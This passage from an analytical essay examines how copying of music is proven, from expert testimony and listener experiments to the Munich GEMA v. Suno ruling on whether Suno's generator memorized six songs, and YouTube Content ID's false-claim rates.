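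Bayes' rule supports drawing the line there. A similarity suggests copying if it is more likely to occur with copying than without it (a likelihood ratio above one), and knowledge of music bears directly on that. To say that the defendant copied, an expert also needs the prior odds. These depend on whether the defendant could have heard the song, for example by receiving a demo tape, and a musicologist has no special knowledge of that.

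Tushnet (2023) would exclude more testimony. She would let an expert testify that similarities exist, but not how likely they are to have come from copying. To estimate that likelihood, an expert would need to know how common a given degree of similarity is among existing songs and how often it results from copying, independent creation or a shared source, and nobody has those figures. Yen's rule might have let Parsons, Selle's expert, explain why the similarity pointed towards copying, while Tushnet's would apparently have limited him to describing it.

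Tushnet is right that an expert cannot honestly give a probability without such data. But jurors who hear only a list of matches will guess for themselves how unusual those matches are, and their guess is likely to be worse than the expert's. An expert who has searched for prior art can at least tell them what the search covered and what it found.

In Musicologize's *Music Expert Witness Services*, a practising musicologist defends the profession by limiting the expert's role to describing musical facts and leaving infringement to the court. This does not fully answer Yen, who objects to expert opinions about copying. Whether someone copied is a question of fact that comes before infringement, and Parsons gave the jury an opinion on it when he ruled out independent composition.

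Courts have often left juries to choose between conflicting experts. In *Swirsky v. Carey*, the trial judge found the plaintiffs' expert, Walser, unconvincing and granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 2004, holding that the judge had compared the songs too mechanically by matching sequences of notes without considering other factors. Musicologize's article *Swirsky v. Carey* concludes from the case that choosing between opposing experts is the jury's job, provided that the plaintiff's expert has analysed the melody, harmony, rhythm and structure rather than merely asserted that the songs sound alike.

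The case for this approach is that opposing lawyers can expose a weak analysis. The Bee Gees' lawyer did so with Parsons, but the jury still found for Selle. Rosenberg worries that jurors defer too readily to experts. She argues that experts notice more detail than other people but are no better at judging whether two songs sound similar.

### The experts in the Christmas song case

Judges can also exclude an expert before any jury hears the case. In March 2025, the judge in the Christmas song case excluded both of the plaintiffs' musicologists, Robert Fink of UCLA and Matthew Sakakeeny of Tulane University. She accepted that they were qualified but rejected their reports because of their methods.

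Fink's report was less than three pages long, and he described it as preliminary. He found four matching pitches in the two settings of the title line but ignored their rhythm, which he later admitted was different. He described many of the shared images as conventional, yet he called the accumulation of similar phrases "striking" without having searched for prior art.

Sakakeeny had not either. He estimated that Carey's song had copied or modified 50% of the earlier song's lyrics. His chart counted "silver bells" and "sleigh rides" in one song as matching "sleigh bells" in the other. It also contained transcription errors, some of which he conceded in his deposition. His percentage depended on how loosely he defined a match. An auditor's figure for how much of a model's output "overlaps" with a book depends on the same choice.

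The plaintiffs had no admissible expert, so a jury had no disagreement between experts to resolve, and Carey won without a trial. In a reply reported in Manila Bulletin's *Mariah Carey didn't steal All I Want for Christmas Is You*, the plaintiffs' lawyer said they had relied on "two esteemed musicologists" and that judges now nearly always dismiss music copyright cases at this stage.

The judge did not say whether Carey had heard the earlier song. Both sides had agreed to deal first with similarity in protected expression, so the US District Court for the Central District of California put all other evidence-gathering on hold. The judge called Ferrara's method reliable because it followed the legal test, including the step of filtering out common material. The excluded reports failed for good reasons, but she had no figure for how often Ferrara's method misses a copy or reports one that does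 not exist.

### What sways a listener

American copyright law also relies on ordinary listeners' overall impression. In 2011, Lund tested how reliable that impression is, using pairs of melodies from *Swirsky v. Carey* and *Gaste v. Kaiserman*. She gave participants a definition of infringement adapted from real jury instructions and played them computer-generated versions of the melodies. According to Begault and colleagues, participants who heard both melodies in the same style rated them as more similar than participants who heard the same melodies in different styles. The key, the instruments and the general sound therefore affected the ratings.

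The experiment covered only two disputes and did not use the commercial recordings, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a real trial. The direction of the error still matters for generated music, because a user who asks for a song in the style of a particular band will often get a similar sound, and a listener may then mistakenly hear a copied melody.

The way someone presents a comparison can also make works seem similar. In *Cottrill v. Spears*, the plaintiffs played a mash-up of the two disputed songs, layered on top of each other. The defence in effect supplied a negative control by making mash-ups with other music and showing that these sounded similar too. The judge found the plaintiffs' mash-up unhelpful.

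Knowing about a dispute may also sway people's judgment. A reviewer who has been told that a model "reproduced" a text may see more likeness between the text and the model's output than one who hasn't, which is a reason to compare them blind.

If people perceive two works as more similar when they know of copying, an overseer cannot use that perceived similarity as independent evidence of copying. The accusation would count twice, first as the reason for the comparison and again by making the works seem more similar.

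### Predicting what courts decide

Algorithms do not know who is suing whom, and they apply the same rule to every pair of songs. Pendzich and Müllensiefen (2009) asked how well they could predict court decisions. They took 20 American melody disputes from 1970 to 2005, of which the plaintiff had won seven, and converted the disputed melodies into sequences of pitch intervals. They then cut each sequence into short elements and gave rare elements more weight. If $C$ is a collection of melodies and $\tau$ an element, its weight is

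$$w(\tau) = \log \frac{\text{number of melodies in } C}{\text{number of melodies in } C \text{ that contain } \tau}.$$

"Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", for example, opens with a repeated note followed by a leap of seven semitones, an element with a weight of 1.57. A repeated note followed by a step down of two semitones occurs three times in the tune, but its weight is only 0.16 because it is so common elsewhere.

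One of their measures takes the plaintiff's melody as its starting point. It adds up the weights of the elements that both melodies contain and divides by the total weight of the plaintiff's melody:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_{\tau \text{ in both}} w(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau \text{ in plaintiff's}} w(\tau)}.$$

A score of 1 means that every element of the plaintiff's melody also appears in the defendant's, though not necessarily in the same order. Material the defendant added does not lower the score. An auditor checking how much of a protected work reappears in a longer output needs a measure with this property.

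The best version of the algorithm agreed with the court in 18 of the 20 cases. Always predicting a win for the defendant would have matched the court in 13. The 95% confidence interval for the algorithm's agreement rate is about 68% to 99%, but this is probably too favourable because the researchers chose the cut-off between "similar" and "not similar" that worked best on these 20 cases and did not test it on new ones.

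*Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) compared algorithms with people. The cases came from seven jurisdictions between 1915 and 2018, and courts had found infringement in 18 and none in 22. The researchers prepared the disputed passages, which lasted 25 seconds on average, as full recordings, as melodies alone and as written lyrics, and collected judgements from 51 participants.

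Participants agreed with the courts most often when they heard the full recordings, in up to 83% of cases. The researchers had expected the melody-only version to produce the closest agreement, because judges have traditionally given melody the most weight. The best algorithm reached 75%, and participants who saw only the lyrics did no better than chance. With 40 cases, the gap between people and algorithms is about three decisions. In the group's earlier pilot, the algorithms did better than people. Two algorithms each matched 12 of 17 decisions, while 20 listeners matched between 50% and 60%. These results do not establish that either people or algorithms are better at matching court decisions.

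The researchers also excluded some of the hardest cases, disputes in which the similarities between the two songs also appear in older public domain works. Musicologize's *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?* questions that choice and argues that a melody is less informative without its harmony. Listeners are most likely to mistake coincidence for copying when the shared material is common, so 83% may overstate how well people would do on a representative set of disputes.

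Agreement with a court is an imperfect measure of being right about copying. Selle's case was in both sets, with "no infringement" as the correct answer. A listener or algorithm that found the two songs remarkably similar was therefore marked wrong, although the judges had ruled against Selle mainly because he lacked evidence that the Bee Gees had access to his song. The same response would have been marked correct if the researchers had used the jury's verdict. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that court decisions may contain errors and that the disputes that reach a final decision are a selected group.

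A predictor of court decisions can still help a lawyer decide whether to settle, but it was trained on the wrong labels for an overseer who needs to judge whether a model memorized a song.

### Newer work on melody

Later researchers have used more cases. *Quantitative Analysis of Melodic Similarity in Music Copyright Infringement Cases* (2024) splits melodies into recurring fragments, much as language models split text into tokens, and compares the results with 108 disputes. Its results matched rulings and perceived similarity better than those of earlier methods, but using more rulings does not solve the problem of treating rulings as the correct answer.

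Hwang and Hwang (2024), in *Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach*, released online in January 2026, plan to study how listeners judge plagiarism without using court decisions. They would write five short piano tracks and alter the melody, rhythm and chords of each by about 0%, 30%, 50% or 100%. Participants would say whether each pair of tracks sounded plagiarized, and Hwang and Hwang would then train a language model to predict the answers. The paper has no results yet. The study would show which changes affect whether listeners call a track plagiarized, but Lund's experiment suggests that listeners may respond to the wrong features.

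For *MelodySim*, Lu, Geist and colleagues (2025) took 1,568 pieces and made three variations of each, keeping the melody nearly intact while changing the instruments, chords, tempo and key. They then trained a model to recognise which recordings came from the same piece. Because the researchers made the variations themselves, they know the source of each one and don't have to rely on a judge to decide what was copied.

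The model correctly classified 97% of the test pairs, which were 546 matching pairs and 546 pairs of unrelated pieces. One in seven of the matching pairs compared a recording with itself. The researchers suspect that the model responds to musical texture as well as melody. Twelve listeners judged that the variations resembled each other more than unrelated pieces did, even in features other than melody, so the model may have had easier clues to use. The researchers have not tested the model on real disputes.

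The model recognised essentially all the matching pairs but also marked about 6% of the unrelated pairs as similar, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of roughly 17. A flag is therefore respectable evidence when an overseer already has one suspected source, but poor evidence in a search for an unknown one. If an overseer compared a generated song with 10,000 unrelated recordings, the model would flag about 600 of them at that rate, and the overseer would still have to pick out the true source from the flagged recordings, if the collection contained it.

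## GEMA v. Suno: judges compare generated songs with the originals

The plaintiff in *GEMA v. Suno* had named an original for each output, so the judges did not have to search for a source. Suno is an American company whose service generates complete songs from text. GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued it over six well-known songs, and Suno did not dispute that it had trained on all six. On 31 July 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that Suno's models had memorized the songs and that its outputs reproduced them. The court granted most of GEMA's claims, but the judgment is not final.

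ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Unofficial English translation of Munich Regional Court's decision in GEMA v. Suno* (2026) is a Google translation. It is unreliable on keys and note names. For example, it gives one song's key as B-flat major in one passage and B major in another.

### Six songs and 338 prompts

GEMA's employees and lawyers gave Suno each song's original lyrics, its title and a short description of its style. They did not specify a melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They submitted each prompt repeatedly, and Suno returned two recordings each time.

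| Song | Style entered | Prompts | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain only) | Latino Pop | 4 | 8 |
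| Total | | 338 | 676 |

From these 676 recordings, GEMA chose the one for each song that it thought showed the infringement most clearly. It said other recordings also infringed, but it did not submit them, even after Suno contested that claim in detail.

GEMA sued only over the music, not the lyrics. Every recording contained the original lyrics because GEMA had typed them in, so only the music could be evidence of what the model had memorized.

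### How the judges reasoned

The judges noted that Suno had trained on the songs and that GEMA's prompts contained no tune. Yet the generated recordings had largely the same tunes as the originals, and the judges found the match too long and too complex to be a coincidence. They concluded that the tunes must have come from the model's parameters, so the model had memorized them.

Suno objected that the prompts contained more musical information than GEMA admitted. A lyric fixes the number of syllables and where the stresses fall, and Suno argued that these determine the rhythm and contour of the melody. It said that the title and genre greatly narrowed the range of songs the model could generate, and that any remaining likeness came from statistical patterns the model had learned.

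The judges accepted that words affect how long notes last and where the accents fall. They denied that words determine pitch, harmony or tempo, because the same text can be set to completely different tunes. "Amazing Grace", for example, can be sung to the tune of "The House of the Rising Sun". But this shows only that other tunes are possible, not how strongly a given lyric steers Suno's model towards one tune. A matching rhythm is also weaker evidence than matching pitches, because GEMA's prompts supplied part of the rhythm.

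Suno also said that its parameters did not have room for even 1% of the training data, and asked why the model would have kept these six songs. The judges thought this irrelevant because GEMA had never claimed that the model stored everything. They were right, and even a small fraction of the training data could include many songs. Suno trained on millions of recordings, and 0.1% of just one million would be a thousand songs. Hits are the most likely to be among them. Suno told the court that its training data can contain several versions of a work, and that the model then learns a stronger link between the work's lyrics or title and its musical features.

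The dispute was also about terms. Suno described memorization as a state in which parts of the model have specialised in recognising a training example, without necessarily storing it. It used "regurgitation" only for outputs that copy a training example exactly, and said that GEMA had not shown any. Its broader term, "memorization effects", also covered outputs that merely resemble a training example, and Suno argued that such effects do not prove memorization. The judges considered it enough that the parameters contained at least part of a song's content, beyond general patterns, and that the song was recognisable in the output. They did not require an exact copy, because the model discards fine detail when it converts sound into tokens, much as an MP3 file omits what people can barely hear.

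All of this depends on knowing that the songs were in the training data. The judges noted that when this is unknown, researchers use entropy and perplexity, which measure how uncertain a model's predictions are. Uncertainty tends to be very low for memorized material, but it can be just as low for a cliché.

### Comparing the notes

At a hearing on 9 March 2026, the judges listened to all six originals and all six outputs. They then worked through printed scores, mostly from a report that GEMA had submitted. Suno's transcription differed in only a few places, so the parties argued much less than usual about which notes count.

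The legal test was whether an average music listener would recognise in the output at least one of the creative elements that make the original a protected work. The judges went through the songs one by one.

"Forever Young" is probably the closest match. Its verse melody descends in thirds, and the output's verse differs only in one passing detail in one bar. Both verses also stop on the same unexpected note, which leaves the phrase sounding unfinished. The accompaniment matches less closely. The output has a G major chord where the original has A minor, and something like D major where the original has D minor.

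The judges found that every note of the verse melody in "Big in Japan" had a counterpart in the output. The generated chorus keeps the original's descending three-note motif and the triplet near its end, but the synthesizer riffs are much simpler.

"Atemlos durch die Nacht" has four distinct melodic sections, which is unusual in Schlager. The output has the same four sections, at the same tempo and in the same key. Both songs also end the phrases of the refrain on a minor chord where a Schlager listener would expect a major one. Matches on unusual features like these deserve extra weight because a generator that had learned only the conventions of Schlager would be unlikely to produce them.

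The verse of "Rasputin" resembles a Turkish folk song, "Kâtibim", and for this song the score shows the folk melody on a third line beneath the original and the output. This layout is useful whenever there may be a common source, because it lets a reader see which older work the output is closer to. According to the judges, the output has the same rhythm as "Rasputin" in the verses, while the folk song's rhythm differs at several points. That favours "Rasputin" as the source, although the lyrics may account for some of the rhythm. The folk song has no refrain, so a close match there would be the best evidence, but the output follows the original less closely in the refrain than in the verses. It keeps the rhythm and only part of the melody, and the judges described the rest as sounding like a second, lower voice.

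"Daddy Cool" looks like the weakest case. The output changes some notes in the verse, simplifies the bass riff and has different string parts. The judges relied heavily on the question-and-answer structure between verse and chorus. For "Mambo No. 5", they had only a refrain to compare, built from one two-bar motif and two variations over a bass that alternates between two notes.

The judges used this one comparison to decide both whether the generated songs infringed and whether the model had memorized the originals. Under German law, a recognisable creative element is enough for infringement. To prove memorization, the match also has to be improbable unless the model had stored the song. Listeners can recognise a tune from fairly little, so a recognisable match may not prove memorization. This difference hardly matters for the verse of "Forever Young", but it might for "Daddy Cool", because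 a model could have learned a question-and-answer structure over a disco beat from many songs.

Hearing the full recordings may also have made the songs seem more alike to the judges. McBrearty (2026), in *The GEMA v Suno Verdict dropped today. So many questions*, cites an account of the hearing in which Suno's lawyers asked for the songs to be compared as plain piano versions. McBrearty, a forensic musicologist, thought the request sensible, but it was apparently unsuccessful. In the full recordings, both songs had the same words and a similar style, which GEMA's prompts had supplied. A piano version would have removed these and left only the part of the music that was in dispute. The printed scores also left out some of what the prompts had supplied, which makes them better evidence than the playback.

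### Prior art and experts

Suno cited other works, mainly to argue that several of the songs were not original enough to protect. For the climb to the high note in "Atemlos", it cited "My Polly", published in 1899, and songs by Rosanne Cash and Noah Cyrus. The judges found the same climb less dramatic in those pieces. Cyrus's song dates from 2018, five years after "Atemlos", so it cannot have been a source, but it is still relevant to how easily songwriters arrive at the climb. For "Forever Young", Suno cited Pachelbel's Canon and Cat Stevens's "Wild World", and the judges saw no relevant similarity to either. They agreed that the "Mambo No. 5" refrain uses a riff from Perez Prado's 1949 recording. They considered the riff generic and based protection on the new vocal part.

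As in *Gray v. Hudson*, the prior art was used to test what copyright protects, not to estimate how common the shared features are. A larger search could also have helped assess memorization. If the verse of "Forever Young" had turned up nearly note for note in ten older songs, the model could have learned it from them without processing "Forever Young".

Both sides submitted reports by private experts. Suno's expert conceded that parts of the songs were original, including a downward leap of a sixth in "Atemlos" and a string riff in "Daddy Cool". He or she also found a low level of creativity in the "Mambo No. 5" refrain. Suno asked for a court-appointed expert as well, but the judges refused on every point.

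The judges said they needed no expert to decide whether the songs were original, because the legal standard is the view of people reasonably familiar with music, and they counted themselves among them. They would have made an exception for an extremely short sequence of notes. The standard for recognisability is the average listener, and the judges thought they met that too. Experiments with listeners give some reason to doubt how reliable such impressions are, but if the test is what an average listener recognises, a judge's own impression is at least relevant.

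The court's refusal to order expert evidence on memorization is harder to defend. The judges said that the question was partly legal and that Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs. German judges can reasonably expect a party to present concrete facts before the court orders expert evidence. But whether a model has stored a song is a technical question, and listening to one output cannot show how often the model would produce such a match if it had not stored the song. An expert with access to Suno's system could have measured that.

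### One recording out of 352

McBrearty wrote on 1 August, the day after the ruling and before its full text was public. He wondered whether GEMA had put musical hints into the style field, whether its staff had refined their prompts step by step, and whether any musicologist other than GEMA's own had been involved. The full text shows that the style entries were short genre labels, the prompts for each song were identical, and both sides had experts.

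His other objection, about selection, still holds. GEMA generated as many as 352 recordings of a song and showed the court one. Suno had also complained about this selection, and about the thousands of targeted prompts. The judges replied that only 338 of GEMA's 3,779 prompts concerned the six songs, and that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because every run starts from the same parameters and the same probabilities. They are right that repetition doesn't change the model, but it does make it more likely that at least one output will closely resemble the original.

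Suppose that a single recording matches the original by chance with probability $p$, and that the recordings are independent. The probability that at least one of $n$ recordings matches is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

| Recordings | $p$ = 1 in 1,000 | $p$ = 1 in 10,000 | $p$ = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 352 ("Atemlos") | 30% | 3.5% | 0.035% |
| 28 ("Daddy Cool") | 2.8% | 0.28% | 0.0028% |
| 8 ("Mambo No. 5") | 0.8% | 0.08% | 0.0008% |

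If each recording had a one in 10,000 chance of matching by accident, "Atemlos" had a 3.5% chance of at least one accidental match, about 43 times the figure for "Mambo No. 5". McBrearty likewise says that a match after four prompts should worry Suno, while one after 176 should not comfort GEMA. However, the "Mambo No. 5" refrain is the shortest and most repetitive of the six, so any one recording is more likely to match it by accident.

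Six matches are much stronger evidence than one. If $p$ were one in 10,000 for every song and the songs were independent, the probability that all six matched by accident would be about 7 in a million billion. This assumes that GEMA tested only these six songs. McBrearty found nine pairs of scores on GEMA's website, including three for songs it did not sue over, and it is unclear what GEMA used its other 3,441 prompts for. In the worst case, all 3,779 prompts were attempts to reproduce some song. They would then have yielded 7,558 recordings and, with $p$ still at one in 10,000, an average of 0.76 accidental matches. Six or more would occur about once in 7,000 such campaigns. With $p$ at one in 1,000, the average would be 7.6, and six matches would be unremarkable.

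Is one in 1,000 plausible? For a long melody built without any knowledge of the original, hardly. With only repeated notes and single steps allowed, as in the count for *Gray v. Hudson*, there are

$$7 \times 3^{19} \approx 8.1 \text{ billion}$$

melodies of 20 notes. Counting a melody as a match even if one of its notes is different allows at most 121 versions, which leaves a chance of about one in 67 million. With 352 attempts, someone would get a match roughly once in 190,000 tries. Real melodies are more alike than that, so the true chance is higher, but there is a great deal of room. Pure coincidence is a poor explanation for the verse of "Forever Young", and the judges noted that Suno had not offered it.

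Suno attributed the similarities to the combination of lyrics, genre and learned patterns. $p$ therefore has to measure how often a model that knows pop music in general, but has not learned a particular song, produces that song's tune when given its words, title and style. Counting possible melodies does not give this rate.

### Does a memorized song need 176 attempts?

McBrearty ends with a question. If he had memorized something, he writes, he wouldn't need 176 attempts to reproduce it, or even four.

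Unlike a person, a model picks each piece of its output partly at random. Llama 1 13B certainly contains the passage from *The Great Gatsby* that it reproduces only about one time in seven when prompted. A song that comes out once in 352 recordings may also be in the model, but a match this rare is harder to distinguish from an accident. Nobody outside the case can tell whether GEMA needed 176 prompts, since the best recording might have come from the first one.

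The judges rejected GEMA's claim that Suno made the songs available to the public, which requires that users can get them at a time of their choosing. They did so because a user might need up to 176 prompts and GEMA had not submitted the other recordings that it said were infringing. On memorization, however, they found it did not matter that GEMA had submitted only one output per song. The two rulings are consistent, since a model can memorize a song that it rarely produces. But the number of failed attempts is relevant to memorization too, because it helps show whether matches occur more often than they would by chance.

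McBrearty doesn't dispute that the outputs are close to the originals. He examined the scores for three of the songs and found the same phrase shapes on the same words, bar after bar. Much of the material is trite on its own, but he accepts that a long series of trite gestures in the same order is not. He is unsure what caused the similarity. He noticed that the outputs for "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool" sometimes use a more conventional chord than the original, which suggests to him that the model was falling back on common musical vocabulary.

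This observation is fair, but it does not distinguish well between the two explanations. A model that had memorized a song imperfectly would probably fill the gaps with conventional chords, as a pianist might when half remembering a piece. As McBrearty himself says, the indistinct D major in "Forever Young" is not conventional in that key, so neither explanation accounts for it well.

He also points out that these songs have been covered, performed and sampled so often that a musician could play the riffs without having heard the original recordings. But GEMA's claim was about the compositions, and a model can learn the composition of "Rasputin" from a cover version. His objection would be serious if the claim were about a particular recording.

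### What control songs would have added

GEMA could have estimated $p$. It represents more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers, according to its *Court rules in favour of music creators*. Some of them surely have finished songs they never released, which Suno cannot have trained on. GEMA's staff could have entered the lyrics, title and style of each unreleased song, run each prompt as often as for the famous songs, and picked the closest recording in the same way.

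This would have tested Suno's argument directly. If lyrics and genre make the model likely to generate a particular tune, giving it the lyrics of an unreleased song should often produce that song's melody. The argument fails if this never happens.

A larger control group provides stronger evidence. If none of 30 control songs produced a match, the true rate of accidental matches per song could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. With no matches among 300 control songs, it would be below about 1%. If memorized songs nearly always produce a match under the same procedure, a match would then multiply the odds of memorization by about 100 or more. Whoever compares the scores should work blind and set the criteria for a match in advance.

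Counting the recordings that failed to match would have taken even less work. Suppose that control songs matched in 0.3% of recordings. One match among the 352 recordings of "Atemlos" is also about 0.3%, so it would be no evidence of memorization. If 340 of the 352 had matched, memorization would be clear without a statistical test, but GEMA's single exhibit would look the same in both cases.

Suno could probably have filled this gap too, because it keeps finished recordings on its own servers, had analysed GEMA's prompts, and knows better than anyone which songs it did not train on. An auditor who asks a developer for evidence should ask for all the outputs of a test, including those that neither side wants to show.

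### A similarity score for generated songs

As evidence that music generators memorize, the judges cited *Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025), which covers Suno and an open model called YuE. The study scores likeness by having an OpenAI audio model rate each pair of original and generated songs from 0 to 1 on melody, rhythm, harmony, vocal identity and style.

Unlike GEMA, Roh and colleagues included comparison groups. Songs generated from unrelated lyrics scored 0.14 on average for melody, rhythm and harmony. Songs generated from paraphrases of the original lyrics scored 0.42, and those from the study's test prompts scored 0.91. The first two groups had only six and eight recordings.

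The last figure also looks too high as a summary. The study's song-by-song results, for eleven songs, average about 0.76 on the same three measures. The melody score for "Let It Be" was 0.45, below the paraphrase group's average of 0.60, so a middling melody score could come from either group.

To check the scorer, Roh and colleagues also compared outputs with the wrong originals. On a scale of 0 to 100, matched pairs scored between 65 and 96 and mismatched pairs between 12 and 30. The scorer can therefore distinguish different songs, but this test doesn't show that it can distinguish a memorized tune from a new tune in the same style with similar vocal phrasing, which is the distinction that mattered in Munich.

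Fifteen listeners, told to ignore the words, rated pairs of originals and YuE outputs from 1 to 5. When YuE received the exact lyrics, the median rating ranged from about 2.9 for English songs to 3.7 for Mandarin songs. With paraphrased lyrics, the medians fell to between 1.6 and 1.8. Of the study's other automatic measures, CoverID agreed best with the listeners.

A median of 2.9 is in the middle of the scale, so even with exact lyrics many outputs were moderately similar at most. If Suno behaves like YuE, GEMA's six exhibits were closer to the originals than a typical output would have been. Like GEMA's test, the study has no control using songs that the models had never encountered. Its comparison groups change the lyrics instead, so it cannot show how often a high score would be a false positive.

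### Other rulings and the appeal

The same court had ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 in another case that GEMA brought. According to RAUE (2026), the law firm that represents GEMA, the judges held that memorizing protected song lyrics in a model can amount to reproducing them under copyright law. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) describes that appeal as pending. Suno said on the day it lost that it disagreed and would consider an appeal, McBrearty reports.

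The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the Munich judgment directly contradicts *Getty v. Stability AI*, the London ruling that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy. The Munich judges attribute part of the wider legal controversy to differing assumptions about the facts. A test with controls could help establish facts such as whether a model contains a particular work.

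## YouTube's Content ID: automatic matching against a catalogue and its false claims

GEMA told the Munich judges which song to compare with each output. YouTube checks uploads without being told which work each one might copy. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft of an audit by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), reports that users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute. Since 2007 YouTube has used Content ID, which automatically compares each upload with a catalogue of recordings that rights holders supply. An overseer who has a large index of protected works, but doesn't know which one an output might copy, is in much the same position.

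### From sound to fingerprint

Content ID relies on audio fingerprinting, which reduces a recording to many short codes that a computer can look up quickly. *Application of Audio Fingerprinting Techniques for Real-Time Scalable Speech Retrieval* (2024) describes the version used by the song-recognition app Shazam. The software makes a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and keeps only the peaks. It pairs up the peaks and calculates a short code, called a hash, from the frequencies and timing of each pair. Then it searches a database for recordings with the same hashes.

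Other systems give every short slice of sound its own code. The one in *Audio Cross Verification Using Dual Alignment Likelihood Ratio Test* (2026) takes a 25-millisecond slice every 10 milliseconds and describes it in 26 bits. Each bit records whether one measure of change in the sound is above or below zero. A minute of audio becomes about 6,000 codes.

A few shared codes prove little, so the software also checks whether they line up in time. If a code occurs at time $t_u$ in the upload and $t_r$ in the catalogue recording, the offset is

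$$t_r - t_u.$$

Suppose that an upload contains a clip starting 60 seconds into a song. A code at second 2 of the clip matches second 62 of the song, and one at second 5 matches second 65, so both offsets are 60. Accidental matches have scattered offsets. Say that 20 codes from a clip turn up by chance in an unrelated track of 200 seconds, and that the software sorts offsets into 2,000 groups of a tenth of a second. The probability that five of them fall into the same group is at most

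$$\binom{20}{5} \times \frac{1}{2000^4} \approx 10^{-9}.$$

With 100 million such tracks in the catalogue, that accident would still happen about once in ten searches, so a larger catalogue needs a stricter threshold. The calculation also assumes that accidental matches are independent, which is doubtful for repetitive music.

### The same recording and the same tune

Fingerprints of this kind survive noise, compression and reverberation, and work with catalogues of tens of millions of pieces (*PeakNetFP*, 2025). Changes in speed or pitch are harder to handle, and researchers have designed special variants for them. A new performance changes the speed, instruments and voice at once, so most of the codes change even if every note is the same. A song from a music generator is usually a new performance in this sense.

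Content ID therefore has a second stage. Based on a patent by Google employees, Arnórsson and colleagues explain that the system first looks for a matching recording (Audio ID) and, if it finds none, compares fingerprints of the melody (Melody ID). The melody stage can recognise a tune in a performance that isn't in the catalogue. In *Dear Google* (2021), a blogger who took part in a new recording of an 1870s Gilbert and Sullivan opera describes how YouTube flagged four segments for using the melodies of "copyrighted" songs.

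The auditors uploaded music whose copyright status they knew, in private videos. One sample consisted of 30-second excerpts from commercial recordings. The other consisted of public-domain classical works, in recordings that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID claims because they are freely licensed.

| | Commercial recordings | Free classical recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Videos uploaded | 4,000 | 790 |
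| Videos claimed | 2,186 (54.7%) | 359 (45.4%) |
| Individual claims | 2,186 | 417 |
| Claims naming the right work | 97.9% | 92.6% |

When Content ID claimed a commercial track, it nearly always named the right one, but it missed 45% of commercial tracks, probably mainly because of gaps in its catalogue. Tracks from the three major labels drew a claim about 94% of the time, against 57% for independent labels. In earlier tests of a similar algorithm, Google engineers had reached about 90% on degraded ten-second snippets and 99.7% on full tracks. If an auditor searches such a catalogue and finds no match, the reason may only be that the work came from a small label. Popular tracks were much better covered than obscure ones, which helps somewhat because models are more likely to memorize popular tracks.

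The classical sample is closer to generated music because its recordings were new performances of tunes that the catalogue might contain. All 417 claims were for the wrong recording, but 386 were for the right composition, which is encouraging for identifying tunes. The rate of missed tunes is unknown because the auditors could not see whether the catalogue held the works in the 431 videos that received no claim.

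Researchers who study generated music have turned to tools that compare melody and harmony. *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics* (Batlle-Roca et al., 2024) presents MiRA, a set of four measures for detecting copied training data in raw audio. One of them is CoverID, the cover-song measure from the study of Suno and YuE. *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026) cautions that the older identification methods were not designed for this purpose.

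### Why the dispute rate is not the error rate

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports the newest figures from YouTube's transparency report. Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, and accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. Most claims involve no human. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims, or 0.51% of the total, and 67.42% of the disputes ended in the uploader's favour.

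Uploaders dispute about 0.5% of Content ID claims, but the other 99.5% are not necessarily correct, because an uploader has to notice a claim, understand it and think it worth contesting. In more than 90% of cases, rights holders leave the video online and collect its advertising revenue, so an uploader who earns nothing from the video loses little by accepting a false claim. An uploader who contests a claim can also lose the video and receive a strike against the channel if the rights holder persists through an appeal and files a formal removal request. Uploaders contest 9.9% of the removals that rights holders request through YouTube's web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. Some of that gap may reflect worse requests, but uploaders also have more reason to object when they lose a video than when they lose a few cents of revenue.

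About 8.7 million disputes went the uploader's way in 2025. If all of those claims were wrong, and every uploader who disputed a wrong claim won, the total number of wrong claims depends on how many wrongly claimed uploaders dispute:

| Wrongly claimed uploaders who dispute | Wrong claims in 2025 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 million | 0.7% |
| 10% | 87 million | 3.5% |
| 2% | 433 million | 17% |

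YouTube's figures fit every row of this table, but they don't establish that the 8.7 million claims were wrong. A claim expires if the claimant does not answer a dispute within 30 days, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, and Google's *Transparency Report* counts such cases as resolved for the uploader. Arnórsson and colleagues report that 21 of 29 disputes ended this way in a small study by Berkowitz (2023), *Algorithmic (In)Tolerance*, which tested the filters with Beethoven's music. Some uploaders presumably win with a bad argument because nobody replied. Claimants also reject some valid disputes, since uploaders who appealed after a rejection won 75% of the time.

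Calculating Content ID's false-positive rate requires both the number of wrong claims and the number of innocent uploads that YouTube scans. The audit measured such a rate directly for its 790 classical videos, because none should have drawn a claim and 45.4% did. Classical recordings are an especially hard case, so this figure does not apply to YouTube as a whole.

### White noise

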